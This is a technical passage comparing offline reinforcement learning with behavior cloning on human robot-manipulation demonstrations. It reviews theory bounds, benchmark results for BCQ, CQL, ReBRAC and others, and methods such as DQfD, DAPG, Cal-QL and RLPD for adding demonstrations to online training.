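Offline checks are therefore more useful for eliminating bad settings than for finding the best one. A critic that predicts returns above 1 in the Can task is certainly wrong, as is one whose estimates grow without limit. Mao and colleagues also suggest starting with a tight constraint for narrow expert demonstrations and a looser one for varied or noisy data. The constraint strengths that ASPC learned followed the same pattern. If these checks reduce 30 candidates to three, comparing those three takes about three and a half hours of robot time.

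## Offline reinforcement learning and behavior cloning compared on human demonstrations

Before choosing a constraint strength, a practitioner has to decide whether to train a critic. Behavior cloning needs no rewards and avoids value-estimation errors because it doesn't use a critic. In theory, offline reinforcement learning can outperform it, sometimes even on expert demonstrations, but it has often done worse on data from human operators.

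### How error grows with the horizon

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compare the two approaches in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* Their theory covers finite tables of states and actions, and it assumes that no episode's return exceeds 1, as in the Can task. It uses four quantities:

- H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, which is 100 at γ = 0.99.
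- |S| is the number of states.
- N is the number of recorded transitions.
- C* is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits the pair to how often the data contain it.

C* is 1 if the optimal policy produced the data. If a demonstrator takes the best action 99% of the time, C* is at least 1.01.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss relative to the optimal policy is at most

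(C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N for behavior cloning, and

√(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N for a pessimistic learner that subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions.

Cloning's first term is the loss from the demonstrators' own mistakes, which more data cannot remove. Its second term comes from states missing from the data. Each of the about H steps in an episode lands in such a state with a probability of roughly |S|/N. The reinforcement learner's square root comes from statistical noise in its value estimates. The square root makes the loss grow more slowly with the horizon, but larger when the data are plentiful and perfect.

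With H = 100 and 10,000 records per state, the bounds are:

| C* | Cloning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.002 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | above 1 | 0.12 |

Cloning has the better guarantee only if the demonstrators are almost flawless. These guarantees are for the worst case, where a single mistake can ruin an episode, so a real clone of a slightly imperfect operator may lose much less than 0.51. Kumar and colleagues show that when C* is exactly 1, no offline algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of |S|H/N, which cloning achieves.

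### Critical states and noisy data

Even an expert's demonstrations can have a C* above 1, because people slip occasionally and the robot may later start from positions that were rare during recording. Whether a critic helps then depends on how many states are critical, meaning that only a few actions are good enough there. The grasp is critical, but while the gripper is far from the can, many movements will work, and the critic can learn from rewards which ones to avoid. Cloning and reinforcement learning do about equally well at critical states, so the critic's advantage comes from the non-critical ones.

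Kumar and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can match or beat behavior cloning when critical states make up at most 1/H of an episode. At γ = 0.99, that limit is about two of the 209 steps in an average mixed-operator Can demonstration, or a tenth of a second, and the grasp probably takes longer. The proof also assumes that the dataset contains every action in every state a minimum number of times. Demonstrators who avoid bad actions do not produce such data, so the proof is weak support for using a critic on expert demonstrations alone.

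The argument for noisy data is stronger. Suppose each state-action pair that matters to the optimal policy makes up at least a fraction b of the data. Again leaving out logarithms, the pessimistic learner loses at most

√(H/(bN)) + H/(bN) + √b + C*|S|/N.

Kumar and colleagues set b to √H/N and conclude that the loss grows only as √H, while cloning's loss grows as H even on expert data. Taken literally, the √H bound is uninformative, since it is already 10 at H = 100 and no policy here can lose more than 1. The formula becomes informative with better coverage, as its first three terms add up to 0.21 at b = 0.01 and a million records. Data from a noisy expert who strays and recovers can therefore train a better policy with offline reinforcement learning than cloning can learn from a noise-free expert.

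### Joining two mediocre demonstrations

Suppose one operator starts with the can on the left, lifts it in 60 steps and then drops it outside the target bin. Another starts with the can on the right, fumbles for 150 steps before lifting it, and places it correctly in 60 more. Both demonstrations pass through the same state just after the lift. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first has a return of 0 and the second has a return of 0.12.

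Suppose a new episode starts with the can on the left. A cloned policy lifts the can in 60 steps, reaches the shared state and copies each operator with probability 0.5, so its expected return is 0.15. In that state, a critic assigns a value of 0.55 to placing the can and 0 to dropping it. A policy that follows the critic finishes in 120 steps, with a return of 0.30. Cloning only the successful demonstration would not work, because it does not include a can on the left.

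One round of policy improvement is enough in this example. More rounds matter when the good continuation is rare in the data, as with the rim grasp and the turn of the wrist. On seven Atari games with noisy data, Kumar and colleagues found that a one-step method did much worse than CQL, even though they used test runs to tune the one-step method but not CQL.

### CQL against cloning

Kumar and colleagues used CQL for their larger experiments as well. They chose its settings and stopping points from the recorded data alone, for example by adding dropout to the critic when its values became extremely negative. For cloning they reported the best checkpoint, which gave it an unfair advantage. These are the scores in percent, averaged over three random seeds. The last column is for CQL trained on an equal amount of data from noisy scripted policies, including failed attempts:

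| Task and expert | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-grasp, scripted | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close-open-grasp, scripted | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick-place-open-grasp, scripted | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Medium AntMaze, scripted | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| Same maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | – |
| Pen, human | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | – |
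| Hammer, human | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
| Door, human | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Relocate, human | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The scripted results support the theory. Noisy data helped greatly, and in the medium maze varied starting positions helped CQL more than they helped cloning. The human results show no advantage for either method. On the three tasks that either could do, cloning averaged 76.8 and tuned CQL 77.1. Tuning determined the outcome of most comparisons, since untuned CQL scored lower than cloning on every task in the table except one manipulation task and relocate, where both scored zero.

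### The robomimic comparison

A year earlier, Mandlekar and colleagues had compared the approaches on robomimic with a less favorable result for reinforcement learning. Their strongest cloning method used a recurrent network, which remembers up to ten recent states, or half a second. For contrast with the human data, they trained agents online with SAC on Lift and Can, saved snapshots along the way and recorded 300 episodes from each. Most snapshots never succeeded, while the last few succeeded 70 to 80% of the time. All the rewards were 1 for success and 0 otherwise. These are success rates in percent:

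| Data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine-generated | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Can, machine-generated | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can, one skilled operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square, one skilled operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Square, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
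| Can, paired successes and failures | 64.0 | 70.0 | 44.7 | 6.0 |

BCQ scored higher than behavior cloning on both machine-generated datasets. On the human datasets shown here, it scored lower except on Lift, where both methods reached 100%. CQL's scores are less informative because Mandlekar and colleagues tuned it mainly on machine-generated Lift data, whereas they tuned BCQ separately for each kind of human data.

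On Square, BCQ scored 32.0 with 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, but only 15.3 when 100 from the two worst operators were added, even though its critic should be most useful when demonstrators vary in skill. The added demonstrations also lowered plain cloning's score from 58.7 to 46.7, but raised the score of cloning with memory from 66.0 to 73.3.

The paired dataset was designed to be easy for reinforcement learning. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and then a failure, in which the arm picked up the can and tossed it out of reach. Behavior cloning with memory is nearly perfect when trained on 100 good demonstrations, so a learner that ignored the tosses should have had a success rate close to 100%. BCQ reached 44.7%, worse than behavior cloning trained on both kinds of demonstration.

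### Why BCQ lost

People act on memory, and adding memory to cloning raised success on multi-operator Square by 25 points. But plain cloning still beat BCQ there by 39 points, and neither method has memory. Robomimic also includes two methods that have memory. Hierarchical cloning predicts a future state to aim for, and a recurrent network outputs the actions to reach it. IRIS is identical except that a critic trained with BCQ selects the target state from several proposals. Adding the critic raised success on machine-generated Lift from 47.3 to 96.0%, but lowered it on multi-operator Square from 60.7 to 52.7% and on Tool Hang, the hardest task, from 30.0 to 11.3%. On the paired data it added about five points, roughly the spread between runs.

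Rewards are another plausible cause. If nearly every demonstration succeeds, the critic can only learn which actions lead to success faster. In a 209-step episode at γ = 0.99, an action that saves ten steps raises the return from 0.122 to 0.135, and a small error in the critic can hide that difference. This may explain why BCQ gained nothing from ordinary demonstrations, but it can't explain the results on the paired data, where half the episodes fail.

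Differences in architecture do not explain the gap. Mandlekar and colleagues gave BCQ's proposal model the same network, learning rate and mixture of Gaussians as their cloned policy, leaving the critic's choice among the proposals as the only difference. BCQ's success rate fell further, to 32.0% on Can with the skilled operator's demonstrations and 4.0% on Square with demonstrations from multiple operators, compared with 95.3% and 52.7% for cloning. They concluded that the critic caused BCQ's poor results.

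The large number of candidate actions probably made the critic's errors worse. BCQ scored 10 candidates when computing training targets and 100 when acting, and the only other setting in the search used 100 and 1,000, respectively. With more candidates, BCQ more often selects a rare action that the critic overrates. Far fewer candidates might have kept BCQ closer to cloning's performance, but the study did not test this.

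Human demonstrations are also narrow. Turning on BCQ's perturbation network, which makes small changes to actions, cut success on the Can task from 88.7% to 8.0% with the skilled operator's data, although it usually helped with machine-generated data. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, suggest that narrowness, dependence on the past and variety of strategy distinguish human demonstrations from scripted ones. They built a simulator whose scripts imitate these properties with smooth random paths, varied grasps and occasional mistakes. On two tasks, cloned policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with unlimited fresh data. Policies that committed to 25 actions at a time, or half a second, did far better.

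Dependence on the past is one possible reason. Another is that choosing less often gives errors fewer chances to build up, but Park and Levine cite evidence against this from human data. A policy that chose a new action at every step, but based it on an older state, performed as well as one that committed to a sequence of actions. The experiments concern cloning, so they do not show how such data affects a critic. They are still a reason to be cautious about Kumar and colleagues' largest gains, which came from scripted manipulation.

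Reporting the best checkpoint inflated the scores, but not by enough to explain the result. Each reported score takes the highest success rate from 40 tests of 50 trials in each training run, then averages it over three runs. A policy with a constant success rate of 50% would score about 65% by this method, an inflation of about 15 points. The gap between BCQ and cloning with memory on multi-operator Square is 64 points.

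Stopping training at the lowest validation loss, however, could have reversed the ranking. In a test on Square with 30% of the skilled operator's demonstrations held out, the best checkpoint of cloning with memory succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. BCQ, at 50.0%, would have looked far better than that second checkpoint. Park and Levine found the same pattern in their simulator, where success kept rising or held steady long after validation loss had started to climb. A fair comparison therefore has to train the cloned policy well past its lowest validation loss.

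### ReBRAC on the Adroit demonstrations

The strongest result for reinforcement learning on human data comes from Tarasov and colleagues, who tested ReBRAC on D4RL's sets of 25 demonstrations. These are normalized scores:

| Task | Cloning | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 34.4 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 37.5 | 103.5 |
| Door | 0.5 | −0.1 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Hammer | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
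| Relocate | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

On pen twirling, ReBRAC tripled behavior cloning's score, and TD3+BC and IQL more than doubled it. But Tarasov and colleagues took the cloning scores from an earlier paper, while they tuned the other three methods in the simulator. In their comparison of flow policies, Park, Li and Levine report a score of 71 for a cloned Gaussian policy on the same task, which would cut ReBRAC's lead from 69 points to about 32. The smaller lead is still a clear advantage, and it shows that a behavior-regularized critic can work with very few human demonstrations.

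The other three tasks show no such advantage. No method solved relocate, and ReBRAC scored no higher than cloning on door or hammer. Cloning's near-zero scores on door and hammer are hard to reconcile with the 86.3% and 71.0% that Kumar and colleagues reported for it. A difference in units can hardly explain so large a gap, so the data, the stopping rule or the implementation probably differed too.

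### States that the policy itself reaches

Even with a good critic, a policy can still fail when it reaches states that no demonstrator visited. Park and colleagues measured this problem by computing the squared difference between a policy's actions and those of a trained expert, which stood in for the optimal policy. They computed it on states in the training data, states in held-out data from the same source, and states the policy reached when it ran.

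Park and colleagues trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks, including pen, hammer and door, and then continued training it online. In many of the tasks, the policy's error decreased during online training only on the states the policy itself reached, and often did not change on the training and held-out states. The error on the policy's own states was also the best predictor of performance. They conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as possible on familiar states, and that the remaining losses often come from unfamiliar ones.

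The measure has two weaknesses. First, a policy can differ from the expert and still act well, for instance by passing an obstacle on the other side. Second, the set of states changes during training. If an improving policy stops reaching difficult states, its average error falls even if it has learned nothing new about how to act in them.

Park and colleagues then asked whether broad data help more than expert data. They recorded expert policies in a large AntMaze and in pen twirling, adding different amounts of noise to the actions. Performance generally improved as the noise broadened the range of states, even though the recorded actions became worse. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' results on noisy data. Both studies used machine experts, though, and random noise is a poor imitation of human errors. People can repeat the same mistakes, which lowers quality without adding much coverage.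 To broaden human data, it is probably more useful to ask a skilled operator to start from awkward positions and recover.

The critic can also help after training has ended. In one of Park and colleagues' methods, the robot adjusts each action just before taking it:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s,a),

where a larger β gives the critic more influence. Another method keeps updating the policy against the fixed critic on states the robot encounters, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Both improved on plain IQL in many of eight tasks. They rely on the critic in unfamiliar states, however, and BCQ's results with its perturbation network suggest that even small shifts of this kind can be harmful after training on narrow human data.

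### Comparisons with current policies

The robomimic comparison used older methods for both behavior cloning and offline reinforcement learning. Current imitation policies usually generate sequences of actions with diffusion or flow models. In offline reinforcement learning, critics can now score whole action sequences, and layer normalization makes the critics more stable.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RoMAN-Flow*, use a design that removes much of the earlier mismatch. They first train a policy by imitation to produce sequences of actions, then continue training the same network with IQL. Their critic estimates a value for every beginning of a recorded sequence. For the first j + 1 actions, the target is

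rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γʲrₜ₊ⱼ + γʲ⁺¹V(sₜ₊ⱼ₊₁),

so a reward informs earlier decisions without passing through every intermediate estimate. The policy then imitates the recorded sequences again, with more weight on those that have a higher advantage. (The method builds on a normalizing flow, a model that can compute the exact probability of a recorded sequence.)

Weighting recorded sequences by a critic's estimates is less prone to the failure that BCQ had on robomimic. If the estimates were pure noise, the weights would be arbitrary, and the result would be a poorer clone of real demonstrations. BCQ picks the action that the critic rates highest among 100 proposals. That choice would also be arbitrary if the estimates were noise, but if the critic overrated unfamiliar actions, it would often be an action nobody took. However, the best possible performance from weighting is lower, since it can only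 favor sequences that someone recorded.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on robomimic, two other simulated benchmarks and real robots. They report that it performed competitively and cut the time needed to choose actions nearly tenfold. These results are for the policy as a whole, so they do not by themselves show how much the rewards add to imitation.

Other recent results on human data are mixed. On pen twirling, FQL did worse than a behavior-cloned Gaussian policy despite its more expressive policy. *AdamO*'s modified optimizer kept TD3+BC from failing on pen twirling, but TD3+BC's scores stayed near zero on door, hammer and relocate.

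The robomimic result therefore holds for BCQ and CQL as Mandlekar and colleagues ran them, and cloning with memory or action sequences is still the strongest baseline on human manipulation data. But the result is not a general rule, because the pen results contradict it and designers can change its most likely causes, an unreliable critic and too many candidates. A decisive test would compare one modern policy before and after reinforcement learning on the same human data, with equal tuning and a stopping rule fixed in advance.

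### What to check before training a critic

It would help to measure a dataset's quality before training on it. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, compare several such measures. The simplest is the average reward per step. With a reward of 1 for success, this equals the success rate divided by the average episode length. If all the demonstrations succeed, it is 0.0086 for the skilled operator's Can demonstrations, which average 116 steps, and 0.0048 for the mixed group's. Mandlekar and colleagues also use length as a proxy for quality, and the worst pair of operators averaged 304 steps.

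Another candidate is the average advantage of the recorded actions. Advantage is defined relative to the average value of the recorded actions, so with exact values the average advantage is zero for every dataset. Any nonzero result must come from estimation error.

Asadulaev and colleagues propose the Bellman-Wasserstein distance instead. It pairs recorded actions a with random actions a′ in the same states so as to minimize the average of

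Q(s,a′) − ‖a′ − a‖²,

where Q is a critic for the behavior policy. On three simulated walkers, this distance had the strongest correlation with the combined score of several offline algorithms. It is doubtful how well it would work for human demonstrations, because it needs the critic's values for random actions, which skilled people almost never take. Its direction is also puzzling. Data far from random behavior should have a low cost by this formula, but the reported distance rises with quality, perhaps because the Q-values rise. It also predicts how well algorithms will do in general, when the practitioner needs to know whether a critic will beat cloning.

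The experiments suggest more direct checks. The first is whether the outcomes differ enough for a critic to learn from them. If every episode succeeds in about the same time, there is little reason to train one. The lengths of the skilled operator's Can demonstrations have a standard deviation of 14 steps, so episodes one standard deviation shorter and longer than the mean have returns of 0.36 and 0.27. For the six operators, the standard deviation is 114 steps and the returns are 0.38 and 0.04. A wide spread makes improvement possible but does not guarantee it, as BCQ's results with the six operators show.

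The next check is whether the demonstrations overlap. For a sample of states, one can find the most similar states in other demonstrations and see whether people acted differently from there and got different results. Without such states, offline reinforcement learning has no segments of different demonstrations to join. It also helps to compare the recorded starting positions with those the robot will face in use, since behavior cloning's guarantee weakens quickly when they differ.

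Pauses or repeated attempts after a failed grasp suggest that the demonstrator was acting partly from memory. They are a reason to use action sequences or a recurrent policy in both offline reinforcement learning and behavior cloning. Otherwise the comparison won't separate the effect of the critic from the effect of memory.

If the data contain almost no failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest running a cloned policy and storing both its successful and failed attempts. This takes some robot time but no further demonstrations, and it produces the kind of noisy data on which CQL did best.

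A short evaluation can reveal a large failure. On multi-operator Square, BCQ succeeds 14% of the time and plain behavior cloning 53%, a gap that about 22 trials per policy can detect. Telling 50% from 60% takes 385. With robomimic's limit of 500 steps per trial, 22 trials take at most nine minutes of robot time for each policy.

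## Adding human demonstrations to online reinforcement learning

When a robot can practice, it can try an action the critic overrates and soon correct the estimate. Demonstrations still help, mainly by showing the learner where the reward is. In the Can task, the only reward comes when the can lands in the right bin. If random movements put it there once in 100,000 episodes (an invented figure), an arm running 209-step episodes would need about 290 hours on average to see its first reward. Until then, the critic learns nothing about which actions help. A single demonstration contains the reward and a full sequence of actions that leads to it.

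A learner can keep demonstrations in its training data, imitate them through an extra loss, add a term based on them to the policy gradient, or pretrain on them before online training. Many methods combine several of these.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

An online learner usually stores its transitions in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. A critic trained on Bellman targets can learn from transitions from any source, so the demonstrations can go into the same buffer.

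Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, did this for Atari games. Their agent, DQfD, first trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates. Ordinary Q-learning would bootstrap from the values of actions the player never took, so DQfD adds a margin loss:

max_a [Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)] − Q(s,a_E).

Here a_E is the player's action, and l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss reaches zero only when the player's action scores at least 0.8 above all the alternatives. In the gripper example, with a smaller margin of 0.1, suppose the critic gives 0.45 to lowering, which the demonstrator chose, 0.10 to closing the fingers and 0.70 to the sideways swing. The swing has the largest sum of value and margin, 0.80. Subtracting 0.45 gives a loss of 0.35, so training reduces the swing's value and increases the value of lowering. DQfD also trains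 on one-step and ten-step Bellman targets, because the margin loss alone would not make the values consistent with future rewards.

Once the agent starts to play, it adds its own transitions to the buffer but never deletes the demonstrations. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations. DQfD samples each transition with probability proportional to (|δ| + ε)^0.4, where δ is its most recent Bellman error and ε is 1 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own transitions. If the critic predicts both perfectly, a demonstration transition is about 16 times as likely to enter a batch as one of the agent's own. If both have an error of 1, it is only 1.3 times as likely. On the hardest games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent sampled demonstrations more often as training went on. Hester and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations became more useful as the agent reached new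 screens.

One person supplied the demonstrations for 42 games, playing each 3 to 12 times. Over the first million steps, DQfD beat a strong Q-learning agent trained without demonstrations on 41 games, and that agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the player's best episode on 14 games, whereas pure imitation stayed below the player's level on all 42. On two test games, removing the margin loss lowered the starting score and slowed learning. Two simpler methods that only put demonstrations in the buffer also did worse than DQfD on both games.

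*Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) adapted the approach to continuous actions. Its method, DDPGfD, keeps demonstrations in a DDPG agent's replay buffer and has no imitation loss. It relies on prioritized sampling, multi-step targets and 40 learning updates for each step the robot takes.

The experiments with DDPGfD used four simulated insertion tasks, such as fitting a plug into a socket. Shaped rewards, which give partial credit for progress, are hard to design for these tasks. A robot rewarded only for bringing the plug closer to its goal got stuck pressing on the outside of the socket. With 100 demonstrations of about five seconds each and a reward only for success, DDPGfD outperformed DDPG with a carefully tuned shaped reward. It usually needed a quarter to half as many steps as the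 demonstrators. For inserting a flexible clip, one demonstration was enough. DDPGfD also learned to insert a clip with a real arm, though the published learning curves cover only two runs.

### A cloning loss that switches itself off

A demonstration in the buffer teaches the critic, but it influences the actor only through the critic's estimates. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, added a direct influence. Their actor maximizes Q while also minimizing

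Σ ‖π(s) − a‖², summed over demonstrated pairs (s,a) for which Q(s,a) > Q(s,π(s)).

The condition is a critic-based filter that drops the cloning loss wherever the critic assigns a higher value to the policy's action than to the demonstrator's. For example, if the demonstrator closed the fingers too early (value 0.10) and the policy now lowers the gripper (value 0.45), the policy no longer has to imitate the mistake.

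The filter can also fail when the policy most needs the demonstration. If the demonstrator lowered the gripper but the policy prefers the sideways swing, which the critic overrates at 0.70, the filter drops the loss there too. An online learner soon tries the swing and learns that it is worth less than the critic estimated, and the filter then restores the loss.

Nair and colleagues tested the method on stacking blocks with a simulated arm, using 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. They combined it with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed episode as a successful attempt to reach wherever the blocks ended up. Some versions also began some practice episodes from states in the demonstrations, which is easy only in a simulator. The success rates are in percent:

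| Blocks and reward | Cloning | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Filtered cloning loss | Filtered loss, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, success only | 65 | 65 | 99 | 97 |
| 3, success only | 1 | 1 | 99 | 89 |
| 4, success only | – | – | 1 | 54 |
| 4, reward per block | 0 | 0 | 91 | 73 |
| 5, reward per block | – | – | 49 | 50 |
| 6, reward per block | – | – | 4 | 32 |

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded on any task where it was tested. The six-block results come from one training run per method, and the four- and five-block results come from two.

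The cloning loss mattered more than its filter. Without the loss, learning to stack three blocks took about twice as long, and taller stacks never succeeded. With four blocks, the arm learned to place one more block and then stop, because another attempt might knock the tower over. The demonstrations in the buffer included higher rewards, but the actor had no incentive to take the risk. The filter sped up learning with three blocks and gave mixed results on the longer tasks.

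### Demonstrations in the policy gradient

DQfD, DDPGfD and the filtered loss all depend on a Q-function, but policy-gradient methods do not have to learn one. They run the current policy and make each action more or less likely according to how well it turned out. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) introduced DAPG (demonstration-augmented policy gradient), which adds demonstrations to such a method.

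DAPG first clones the demonstrations. It then practices, following the gradient

g = Σ_{(s,a) from practice} ∇log π(a|s) A(s,a) + Σ_{(s,a) from demonstrations} ∇log π(a|s) w_k.

The first sum is the usual policy gradient, and the second is the gradient of behavior cloning. Ideally, each demonstrated action would have its own advantage as its weight, but estimating that would require extra practice runs. DAPG therefore gives all of them the same weight at iteration k:

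w_k = λ₀λ₁ᵏ × (highest advantage in the current practice data), with λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.95.

A larger λ₀ or λ₁ tightens the constraint. The weight, measured relative to the highest advantage, halves about every 14 iterations and is 7% of its initial size after 52. The demonstrators' actions are probably at least as good as the policy's early in training, but the policy may later become as good as the demonstrators, and imitation would then hold it back.

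Rajeswaran and colleagues kept using the demonstrations after cloning because different parts of them become useful at different times. The cloned policy for hammering could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Once practice has made the grasp reliable, the policy can learn what to do next from the recorded swings.

They tested DAPG on the four Adroit hand tasks, with 25 demonstrations for each. The figures are hours of simulated robot time needed to reach 90% success:

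| Task | DAPG, success reward only | No demonstrations, shaped reward | No demonstrations, success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocating a ball | 5.8 | 98 | never |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16 | never |
| Repositioning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

Compared with using a shaped reward, demonstrations cut training time by a factor of 3.5 to 17 on the three tasks with human data. The reduction was even larger on the pen task, but a trained agent supplied those demonstrations because people found the task too hard without a sense of touch. Policies trained with demonstrations also produced more natural movements and worked better when an object's size or mass changed.

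This robustness has limits. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) trained DAPG to relocate objects within a strip of table 0.3 meters wide. DAPG succeeded more than 95% of the time there, but only 69% of the time on a strip 0.5 meters wide. The original experiments were all in simulation, but *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later used DAPG to speed up learning on real robot hands.

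DAPG clearly beat DDPGfD on all four tasks, but it discards its practice data after each update. When Nair and colleagues tested AWAC on the simulated runner HalfCheetah, they found that methods that do this were about ten times slower than actor-critic methods that reuse old data. DAPG may therefore have beaten DDPGfD more because critics were unstable in 2017 than because it made better use of demonstrations.

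### Why performance drops when practice begins

Pretraining gives the robot a reasonable policy from its first episode, but that policy often gets worse before it improves. The simplest cause is a mismatch between the actor and the critic. In the block-stacking experiments, cloning followed by reinforcement learning did no better than cloning alone. The actor started out competent but the critic did not, so the critic's gradients were meaningless and destroyed the cloned policy within the first round of training. Training the critic on stored data first helped only if the data came from the current policy.

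A policy can also deteriorate when both the actor and the critic were trained offline. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) traced CQL's drop in performance to the scale of its value estimates. CQL deliberately underestimates, and its estimates can fall below the value of almost any reasonable policy. Suppose lowering the gripper is worth 0.45, but CQL estimates it at 0.05. During practice, the arm happens to close its fingers early, which is worth 0.10, and the critic learns this value correctly. The worse action now looks twice as good, so the actor switches to it. On a simulated pick-and-place task, CQL's success rate recovered only as its values rose to a realistic scale.

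Low values can also spread through bootstrapping. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studies fine-tuning on new experience alone. The policy soon reaches states that are not in the dataset, where a pessimistic critic gives low values to nearly every action. Those values enter the targets for the steps that led there, so good actions lose value too. Here extrapolation error makes values too low, the opposite of what happened with the overestimated swing.

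Zhou and colleagues distinguish a temporary drop in performance, which may be unavoidable, from lasting damage. On one Kitchen task, CQL and IQL fell to almost no successes and never recovered when they trained without the old data. Keeping the old data prevented this.

### Constraints that outlive their purpose

Keeping the offline constraint during online training can prevent a drop in performance, but it can also make learning very slow. In the HalfCheetah tests, BEAR started well after offline training but then hardly improved. With a looser constraint, its performance dropped early on instead.

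Nair and colleagues attribute BEAR's difficulty online to its model of the behavior policy. Offline, BEAR fits this model once, to fixed data. Online, the data keep changing as the policy changes, and they found that the model fitted the data less and less well. The constraint then keeps the policy close to an inaccurate estimate of the behavior that produced the data. Even a perfect model of the original demonstrators would be a problem if the robot found a better action that they never took, because a KL penalty on that action would be infinite.

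AWAC applies its advantage-weighted cloning to the whole buffer, including new experience, without modeling anyone's behavior, so the constraint changes as the robot practices. Suppose the robot discovers a grasp with an advantage of 0.2, while the other recorded actions have advantages near 0. At β = 0.05, the new grasp has a weight of 55. If it makes up 1% of the records near that state, the ideal policy chooses it 36% of the time. At 5% of the records, this rises to 74%. Each time the robot uses the grasp, it adds another record to the buffer, so the constraint loosens where practice has found a better action.

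AWAC improved faster than BEAR on HalfCheetah, but its constraint still slows its learning. AWAC, IQL and TD3+BC all improved slowly on the pick-and-place task that Nakamoto and colleagues used to diagnose CQL.

Cal-QL keeps CQL's pessimism but limits how far it can go. Nakamoto and colleagues write CQL's penalty as the average of Q over the policy's actions minus its average over recorded actions. Cal-QL changes the first part, so that the penalty becomes

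E_{a∼π}[max(Q(s,a), V^μ(s))] − E_{a∼D}[Q(s,a)],

where V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy, normally the behavior policy. If Q(s,a) is already below V^μ(s), the maximum no longer depends on Q, so the penalty stops pushing it down. The recorded returns provide an estimate of V^μ without any bootstrapping. In the gripper example, V^μ is 0.40, so the estimate for lowering should stay near or above 0.40, and learning that an early grasp is worth 0.10 no longer tempts the actor. A neural network cannot guarantee this in every state. Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL beat the best earlier methods on 9 of 11 fine-tuning tasks.

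### RLPD and training without a constraint

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) dropped both the constraint and the pretraining. Their method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), trains SAC from randomly initialized networks, drawing half of every batch from the prior data and half from new experience.

This fixed split matters because the two sources can differ greatly in size. With a million old transitions and 10,000 new ones, uniform sampling would put only two or three new transitions in a batch of 256. With the 62,756 mixed-operator Can transitions and a million new ones, a batch would include about 15 old ones. About one in 209 demonstration transitions is rewarded, so about one batch in 14 would contain a demonstrated reward. RLPD's 128 old transitions contain 0.6 demonstrated rewards on average, so nearly half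 of its batches include at least one. More frequent rewards don't fully explain the benefit of equal sampling. On door opening, Ball and colleagues found that equal sampling made learning more stable, although uniform sampling explored just as well. Changing the old data's share from half to a quarter made little difference on most tasks.

RLPD uses layer normalization and an ensemble of ten critics to prevent value estimates from diverging. It also performs many updates per step, so that the value estimates of earlier states quickly reflect rewards in the old data. The policy can still try unfamiliar actions.

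In the hardest test with human data, Ball and colleagues gave RLPD only the 22 expert human demonstrations from each of three Adroit tasks. It still outperformed earlier methods that had used the full datasets of about 500 episodes. Without layer normalization, it made no progress on any task. This supports the suspicion that an unstable critic, not the use of a replay buffer, limited DDPGfD's performance on the Adroit hand.

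RLPD also solved all six AntMaze tasks within 300,000 steps. Its drawback is that the robot starts out moving at random. This only wastes computing time in a simulator, but a real arm may damage itself or its surroundings.

Zhou and colleagues made the opposite choice in WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning), which keeps the pretrained policy and critic but discards the old data. The pretrained policy first runs unchanged for 5,000 steps to collect new data. SAC then trains both networks on this data and later experience, with no pessimism or behavior constraint. The initial steps give the critic examples of the states the policy visits, which prevents the downward spiral. Without these steps, learning was slower or much less consistent.

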